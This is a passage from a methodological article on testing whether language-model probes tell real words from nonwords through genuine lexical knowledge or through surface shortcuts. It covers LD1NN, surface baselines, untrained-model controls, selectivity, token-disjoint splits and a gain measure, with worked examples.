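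The translations scored 0.59 for similarity in meaning to the originals, compared with 0.43 for similarity to random passages of the same genre. One translation reproduced an unpublished student essay almost intact. Replacing every content word with "BLANK" gave the same average score, so the spelling of the nonwords wasn't necessary. The remaining words, endings and punctuation evidently narrow down the meaning a great deal. Even in the short example by Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, "very much" suggests that "povicated" means something like "enjoyed".

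This probably had little effect on the 2021 results, because those probes used single sentences and Lupyan and Yang found that translations improved with more context. They also report that only reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did the task well. But in longer passages, a current model might infer that one nonword means "law" and another "court", and a probe could then use the connection between them. For such cases, *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) usefully compares Wuggy-based nonword sentences with shuffled real words, which keep word meanings without sentence structure, and shuffled nonwords, which keep neither.

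## Checking a test set and a probe for shortcuts

A researcher can find many shortcuts before running a language model, by checking whether the words and nonwords differ in length, spelling or tokens. If a simple program can separate the two groups using only these properties, a probe may be doing the same.

### LD1NN

Keuleers and Brysbaert, who also created Wuggy, introduced LD1NN in 2011 to check the lists psychologists use in lexical decision experiments. New and colleagues later used it to compare nonword generators. The name stands for Levenshtein distance and one nearest neighbor. Levenshtein distance is the fewest letters you have to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another, so "milk" and "misk" are at distance 1.

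Keuleers included the algorithm in a software package for word recognition research. It goes through a list in the order in which a participant would see it. RDocumentation's *ldknn*, the package's manual page, gives three steps for each string:

1. Compute its distance from every earlier string.
2. Find the earlier strings at the smallest distance.
3. Use the share of words among them as the probability that the new string is a word.

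The first string has nothing before it, so the version in Wuggy gives it a probability of 0.5. The table shows the procedure for six strings.

| Order | String | Label | Nearest earlier strings | Distance | Probability of "word" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | milk | Word | None | – | 0.5 |
| 2 | misk | Nonword | milk | 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | silk | Word | milk | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | mirl | Nonword | milk, misk | 2 | 0.5 |
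| 5 | disk | Word | misk | 1 | 0.0 |
| 6 | tilk | Nonword | milk, silk | 1 | 1.0 |

The average probability is 0.50 for the words and 0.83 for the nonwords, so LD1NN does worse than guessing. The nonwords are close copies of words in the list, which leads the algorithm to classify them as words. Reversing the order of the six strings changes the averages to 0.11 and 0.67, so researchers should shuffle the list several times and average the results. A list with all the words first would be useless because every word would have only words before it.

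A logistic regression summarizes the result by predicting the true labels from the probabilities. Its odds ratio is the odds that a string is a word when LD1NN's probability is 1, divided by those odds when the probability is 0. A ratio of 1 means no bias. The six strings above give 0.06, which is far from 1 but not significant with so few strings (p = 0.31). An example in Wuggy's documentation, with ten words such as "rats" and "road" and ten Wuggy nonwords, gives 1.08 (p = 0.87). That list is also too short to show a bias like the one New and colleagues found in Wuggy's French output.

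In earlier lexical decision experiments, Keuleers and Brysbaert found odds from 0.34 to 4.1. Odds below 1 indicate bias just as odds above 1 do, and 0.34 is about as far from neutral as 2.9 (1/0.34). If similar spellings produced similar hidden states, a nearest-neighbor probe would tend to lose accuracy on a list with odds below 1. A more flexible probe could learn the reversed pattern and gain accuracy.

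Keuleers and Brysbaert also compared LD1NN's probabilities with human response times from three large lexical decision studies. People responded to words faster when the probabilities favored a "word" response and slower when they favored a "nonword" response. The comparison is correlational, but it suggests that similarities among the strings in a list help or hinder human readers too.

### A Spanish example

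Aguasvivas, Carreiras and colleagues (2018), in *SPALEX*, applied LD1NN to an online test of Spanish vocabulary. Their database covers 169,628 native speakers. Each session had 70 words and 30 nonwords, drawn at random from 45,389 words and 56,855 nonwords. They made the nonwords with Wuggy and removed candidates that were inflected forms of real words. They ran LD1NN on a random sample of 500 participants and found average odds of 2.6 (SD 0.36), which they considered consistent with the earlier range of 0.34 to 4.1.

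That range includes some strongly biased lists, so falling within it isn't reassuring. Whether 2.6 is a bad result depends on what the odds measure. Aguasvivas and colleagues describe them as the odds that LD1NN selects "word" over "nonword". In a list with 70% words, even without any cue in the spelling, a neighbor picked at random would be a word 70% of the time, giving odds of 70/30, or about 2.3. In the regression RDocumentation describes, however, the proportion of words has little effect on the odds, so 2.6 would mean a substantial bias.

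The small standard deviation suggests that 2.6 mostly reflects the proportion of words. If each run covered one participant's 100 strings, an odds ratio from a regression would have a standard deviation of at least about 1.1 between participants, roughly three times the reported figure. The Spanish lists may therefore have had little bias. Anyone who uses unequal numbers of words and nonwords should state which kind of odds they report.

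A ratio of 1 doesn't rule out shortcuts, because opposite biases can cancel out. Replacing one letter in a word produces a nonword close to that word, which lowers the odds, while unusual letter sequences may make the nonwords resemble each other, which raises them. LD1NN compares letters, so it can miss differences that appear only after tokenization. A researcher could adapt it by counting changes in tokens instead of letters, so that "direct + ing" and "direct + ly" would be at distance 1.

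### Surface baselines

LD1NN can indicate that a test set contains a shortcut, but it doesn't identify the cue. To find the cue, a researcher can train a series of simple classifiers, each using one more property of the strings than the last. The classifiers should use the same training and test items as the probe, so that their scores, called surface baselines, are directly comparable with the probe's.

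| Baseline | Shortcut it detects | Where a high score is likely |
|---|---|---|
| Number of letters and tokens | One group is shorter or splits into more pieces | One-syllable ARC items against long words |
| Identity of the last token | Some endings occur mostly in one group | ARC items against words ending in "ing" or "ness" |
| Letter pairs and triples | One group has more typical spelling or more familiar affixes | Default Wuggy output in French |
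| Corpus counts of token sequences | The tokens of real words occur together more often | Token-shuffled nonwords |

The classifier for length and token count can group the training strings by both numbers and give each test string the more common label in its group. For example, if most training strings with five letters and three tokens are nonwords, it labels every such test string a nonword. The token counts have to come from the tokenizer of the model under study.

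The last-token baseline estimates how often each token ends a word rather than a nonword. If b is the last token, and n_word(b) and n_non(b) are the numbers of training words and nonwords that end in it, then

P(word | b) = (n_word(b) + 1) / (n_word(b) + n_non(b) + 2)

The added 1 and 2 keep rare tokens from producing extreme estimates. If "outh" ends three training nonwords and no words, the estimate is 1/5, or 0.2. A token that never ends a training item gets 0.5, which favors neither class. Reporting how many test items end in such a token helps readers interpret a low score, which could mean that the set is balanced or just that most endings are new.

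For spelling, a researcher can build two letter chains like those described earlier, one from the training words and one from the training nonwords. Each chain gives a test string w a log probability, S_word(w) or S_non(w), and the classifier uses the difference:

D(w) = S_word(w) − S_non(w)

A positive difference means the spelling fits the training words better. Because the classifier learns from both groups, it can also detect nonwords whose spelling is too typical, as in some of UniPseudo's English output. A chain of triples also learns common suffixes, since "-ness" contributes "nes" and "ess", so a high score needs a further check for whether affixes are responsible. The chains are built without the test strings, so real words don't get an unfair advantage from having been counted.

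Corpus counts address the cue that token shuffling leaves in place, and that the penultimate-token control couldn't rule out. One common measure, pointwise mutual information, compares how often two tokens occur next to each other with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(a, b) = ln(N × c(a, b) / (c(a) × c(b)))

Here c(a, b) is the number of times token b directly follows token a, c(a) and c(b) are the counts of the individual tokens, and N is the total number of adjacent pairs in the corpus. Suppose a corpus has 100 million pairs, "un" occurs 200,000 times and "h" occurs 500,000 times. "h" would then follow "un" about 1,000 times by chance. If it follows "un" 4,000 times, the pair's PMI is ln(4), or about 1.4. The classifier can score a string by the lowest PMI among its pairs. A small constant is first added to every count so that pairs that never occur in the corpus still get a score.

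The baseline depends on what is counted in the corpus. If researchers count the whole sequence "un + h + appiness", the baseline is effectively a dictionary, because real words have been written before and most nonwords haven't. To measure only how familiar the parts are, they should count adjacent token pairs and exclude occurrences inside the test word itself. This leaves almost nothing to count for two-token words, so the baseline is informative mainly for strings of at least three tokens, and researchers should report results for those strings separately.

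Each later baseline should keep the earlier properties and add new ones. If a baseline using length and token count scores 60%, and adding the last token raises the score to 75%, the last token contributes 15 points beyond those two properties. A baseline score near 50% shows only that that particular classifier found no cue. A more flexible classifier might find, for instance, that medium-length strings are words while short and long ones are nonwords.

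### An untrained copy of the model

Surface baselines show which cues the strings contain, but not how much of a probe's success could come from them. One way to find out is to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the language model, which has the same tokenizer and layers but random weights.

An untrained model still gives each token its own vector, and its attention layers mix in information from earlier tokens. A probe can therefore use its hidden states to identify the last token and perhaps how many came before. On a perfectly shuffled set, the probe should score close to 50%. A score of 75% on ARC items would mean that tokens alone can produce much of the separation. But an untrained model hasn't learned which tokens usually occur together, so this check doesn't replace the corpus counts.

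In some probing experiments, untrained copies of a model scored almost as well as the trained model. Many researchers concluded that the probes were learning the task themselves instead of finding knowledge in the model. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) examined whether the test items partly explained these scores. The paper studied 17 datasets in which a probe assigns grammatical or semantic labels to parts of a sentence, such as labeling "Met" as a noun in "The Met is closing soon".

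Many test items also appeared in the training data. The researchers defined a rule that needs no language model and gives an item its training label if it had only one. They then removed the test items that this rule could handle and compared trained and untrained versions of BERT and RoBERTa on the rest. The table gives results for BERT with a linear probe. The researchers report the scores on the remaining items and the percentage drops, from which one can calculate the scores on all items.

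| Task | Items the rule handles | Trained, all items | Untrained, all items | Trained, remaining items | Untrained, remaining items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (English Web Treebank) | 90% | 94% | 63% | 80% | 26% |
| Type of name (CoNLL-2003) | 87% | 97% | 83% | 88% | 54% |
| Whether two words are linked (English Web Treebank) | 42% | 70% | 66% | 67% | 63% |
| Relation between two nouns (SemEval) | 3% | 56% | 23% | 55% | 22% |

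The gap between the trained and untrained models grew from 14 to 34 points for names and from 31 to 54 for parts of speech. The untrained models lost more accuracy than the trained ones in 11 of the 17 datasets. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that biased test items largely explain why trained and untrained models had seemed so similar.

Their own results support a somewhat weaker conclusion. The trained model was already well ahead on the full test in three of the four tasks shown, so the repeated items hid only part of its advantage. For links between words, the two models stayed within four points of each other even after the filtering, so repetition can't be the main reason for their similarity. The remaining items are also harder. They include words that never appeared in the training data and words with several possible labels, and both require context, which a trained model is better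 at using.

In one dataset, scores rose after the filtering. About 78% of its test items had the same label, and when the researchers balanced the labels, the scores fell as expected. Removing easy items from a word test could likewise leave unequal numbers of words and nonwords, so the balance is worth checking afterward.

A word test normally contains each string only once, so a probe can't memorize whole strings, but it can memorize tokens. A researcher could apply the same rule to last tokens. If "outh" ends only nonwords in the training data, the rule labels every test string that ends in "outh" a nonword. The researcher could then remove every item the rule gets right, rebalance the labels, and measure how much of the probe's accuracy remains without such endings.

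### Shuffled labels and selectivity

Shuffling the labels, as Busigin and Pinter did, can reveal errors in the procedure but not shortcuts. One such error comes from choosing the best layer. Suppose a researcher tests a probe on 200 strings, at the input and at each of a model's 32 layers, and reports the highest score. With meaningless labels, the standard error at each layer is 3.5 percentage points, and the best of 33 independent scores would average about 57%. Neighboring layers have similar hidden states, so the actual average would be lower. Repeating the whole analysis with shuffled labels would measure that average, and choosing the layer on separate validation items would avoid the problem.

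In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a stricter check, the control task. It gives each word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. "Walked" might get label 3 and "jumped" label 7, in both the training and the test data. The labels carry no linguistic information, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing which word has which label. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

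selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 89% on the real task and 85% on the control task has a selectivity of only 4 points. It is good at memorizing, so its high score on the real task is weaker evidence that the representations encode the property being probed. Hewitt and Liang found that simpler probes tend to be more selective.

But selectivity detects only the memorization of individual words. Li and Subramani (2025) used it in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, a study of 25 models and six languages. For English, their linear probes predicted a word's inflection, such as past tense, with 90% to 100% accuracy at every layer. The probes used the last token of each word, which often contains an ending such as "-ed". That ending helps a probe recognize "walked" and "jumped" as past tenses, but it doesn't help with the control task, where the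 two words have unrelated random labels. A probe that relied entirely on "-ed" could therefore have high selectivity. So could a probe that relied on word length, if all the nonwords in a test set were short.

A word test also needs a control task other than assigning each string a random label. If every string appears only once, memorizing those labels doesn't help a probe on the test items, so any probe would score about 50% on the control task.

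The researcher can instead assign a random label to each last token. All strings ending in "ing" might get label A and all those ending in "ly" label B, whether they are words or not. The control score then measures how easily the probe can learn a rule based on last tokens. Before the first layer, a nearest-neighbor probe should predict these labels almost perfectly for common endings, because "ing" has the same vector in every string.

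A high control score shows that the probe could have used last tokens in the real test if the set allowed it, but doesn't prove that it did. The shortcut is a serious possibility when the last-token baseline is also high. If that baseline is 50%, as in a perfectly shuffled set, even a probe that memorizes easily can't gain anything from last tokens alone.

### Splits without shared stems or tokens

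A probe can't reuse what it has learned about particular tokens if those tokens never appear in the test data. It is fairly easy to keep strings with the same stem, such as "quickness" and "quickment", together in either the training or the test data, and Busigin and Pinter did much the same with the splits of each word.

Separating every token is much harder. In the earlier shuffling example, "directing" shares "direct" with "directly", which shares "ly" with "quickly", which shares "quick" with "quickeum", and so on through "museum", "musitter", "glitter" and "gling", which shares "ing" with "directing". Any division of these eight strings leaves at least one token on both sides. Shuffling creates these links because it builds nonwords from the tokens of real words.

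To keep training and test strings from sharing tokens, a researcher can divide the tokens first. Suppose a random fifth of the tokens are reserved for testing, and the researcher keeps only strings whose tokens are all on the same side of the split. A two-token string has a 0.8², or 64%, chance of going into the training data and a 0.2², or 4%, chance of going into the test data. The researcher has to discard the other 32%. Longer strings are kept less often. With the mix of lengths that Kaplan and colleagues used, about 11,400 of their 20,000 items would remain for training and about 490 for testing. At 89% accuracy, the margin of error on the test items would be almost three percentage points.

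The researcher should divide the real words this way before making any nonwords, and then shuffle tokens separately within the training and test words. Each set will then have the same tokens in its words and nonwords. If the researcher shuffles first, removing strings afterward can leave the words and nonwords in a set with different tokens.

A lower score on the new split could mean that the probe had relied on particular tokens, but it could also result from having less training data. To distinguish these, the researcher can make an ordinary random split with the same number of training and test items. If the probe scores 88% on the random split and 76% on the split without shared tokens, the amount of data can't explain the difference. A nearest-neighbor probe may still score lower only because the new tokens put the test items far from all the training items.

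This kind of split also leaves general cues intact. If the nonwords are shorter than the words, they will be shorter on both sides of the split, and the probe can use length to classify tokens it has never seen.

### Gain over the baseline

To compare different nonword sets, a researcher needs to take both the probe's accuracy and the baseline into account. One simple measure is the share of the baseline's errors that the probe eliminates. If A is the probe's accuracy and B is the accuracy of the best surface baseline, then

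gain = (A − B) / (1 − B)

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Nonword set | Probe (A) | Best baseline (B) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 95% | 90% | 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.50 |
| Set 2 | 89% | 70% | 0.19 / 0.30 = 0.63 |

The probe has higher accuracy on set 1 but a higher gain on set 2. Set 2 therefore gives stronger evidence that the hidden states contain information beyond the surface cues, even though its words and nonwords are harder to separate.

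The gain is also the lowest accuracy the probe can have on the items the baseline gets wrong. The earlier lower bound for the phoneme model in Goriely and colleagues' paper came from the same formula.

Gains are less precise than accuracies, especially when the baseline is high. In set 1, one percentage point of accuracy changes the gain by 0.10. If each set had 1,000 test items and the errors were independent, the difference between gains of 0.50 and 0.63 would be about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. With 4,000 items, it would be about 2.9 standard errors.

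Wrong labels also lower the gain, because the formula assumes that a perfect score is possible. If accidental words limit even a perfect probe to 97.5%, a researcher can replace the 1 in the denominator with 0.975. For set 2, this raises the gain from 0.63 to 0.69. The limit is lower still when the labels are single judgments by individual readers. *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?* (Diependaele, Brysbaert and Neri, 2012) analyzes data from 39 participants who judged the same block of 500 Dutch strings twice, usually several weeks apart. Because the participants were inconsistent, the paper estimates that even an ideal model could predict only 83% to 91% of their choices. Averaging the judgments of many readers would give more stable labels.

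A more basic problem is that a model can encode both which strings are words and a surface cue. Suppose a probe could reach 95% on any set using only the model's information about word status. The probe's gain would be 0.83 over a baseline of 70% but only 0.50 over a baseline of 90%, even though the model encodes the same information in both cases. A low gain can therefore mean that the set is too easy to show what the model encodes. Even when the gain is high, the probe may have used a surface cue that none of the baselines captured, rather than information about word status.

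The probe's accuracy on the test items that the baseline gets wrong is more informative. A probe that relied only on the baseline's cues would get most of these items wrong too. In set 1, the gain means that the probe got at least 50% of them right, but it could have got many more. If it got 97% of the baseline's correct items right, it must have got 77% of the others right, since 0.90 × 97% + 0.10 × 77% is about 95%.

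These items resemble inverted pairs, because their surface properties point to the wrong label. They are also likely to include many of the mislabeled strings. An accidental word such as "directly" is labeled a nonword but has the spelling and token sequence of a word, so a good baseline will accept it and be marked wrong. Researchers should therefore apply the dictionary and pronunciation filters described earlier before they interpret a probe's errors on these items.
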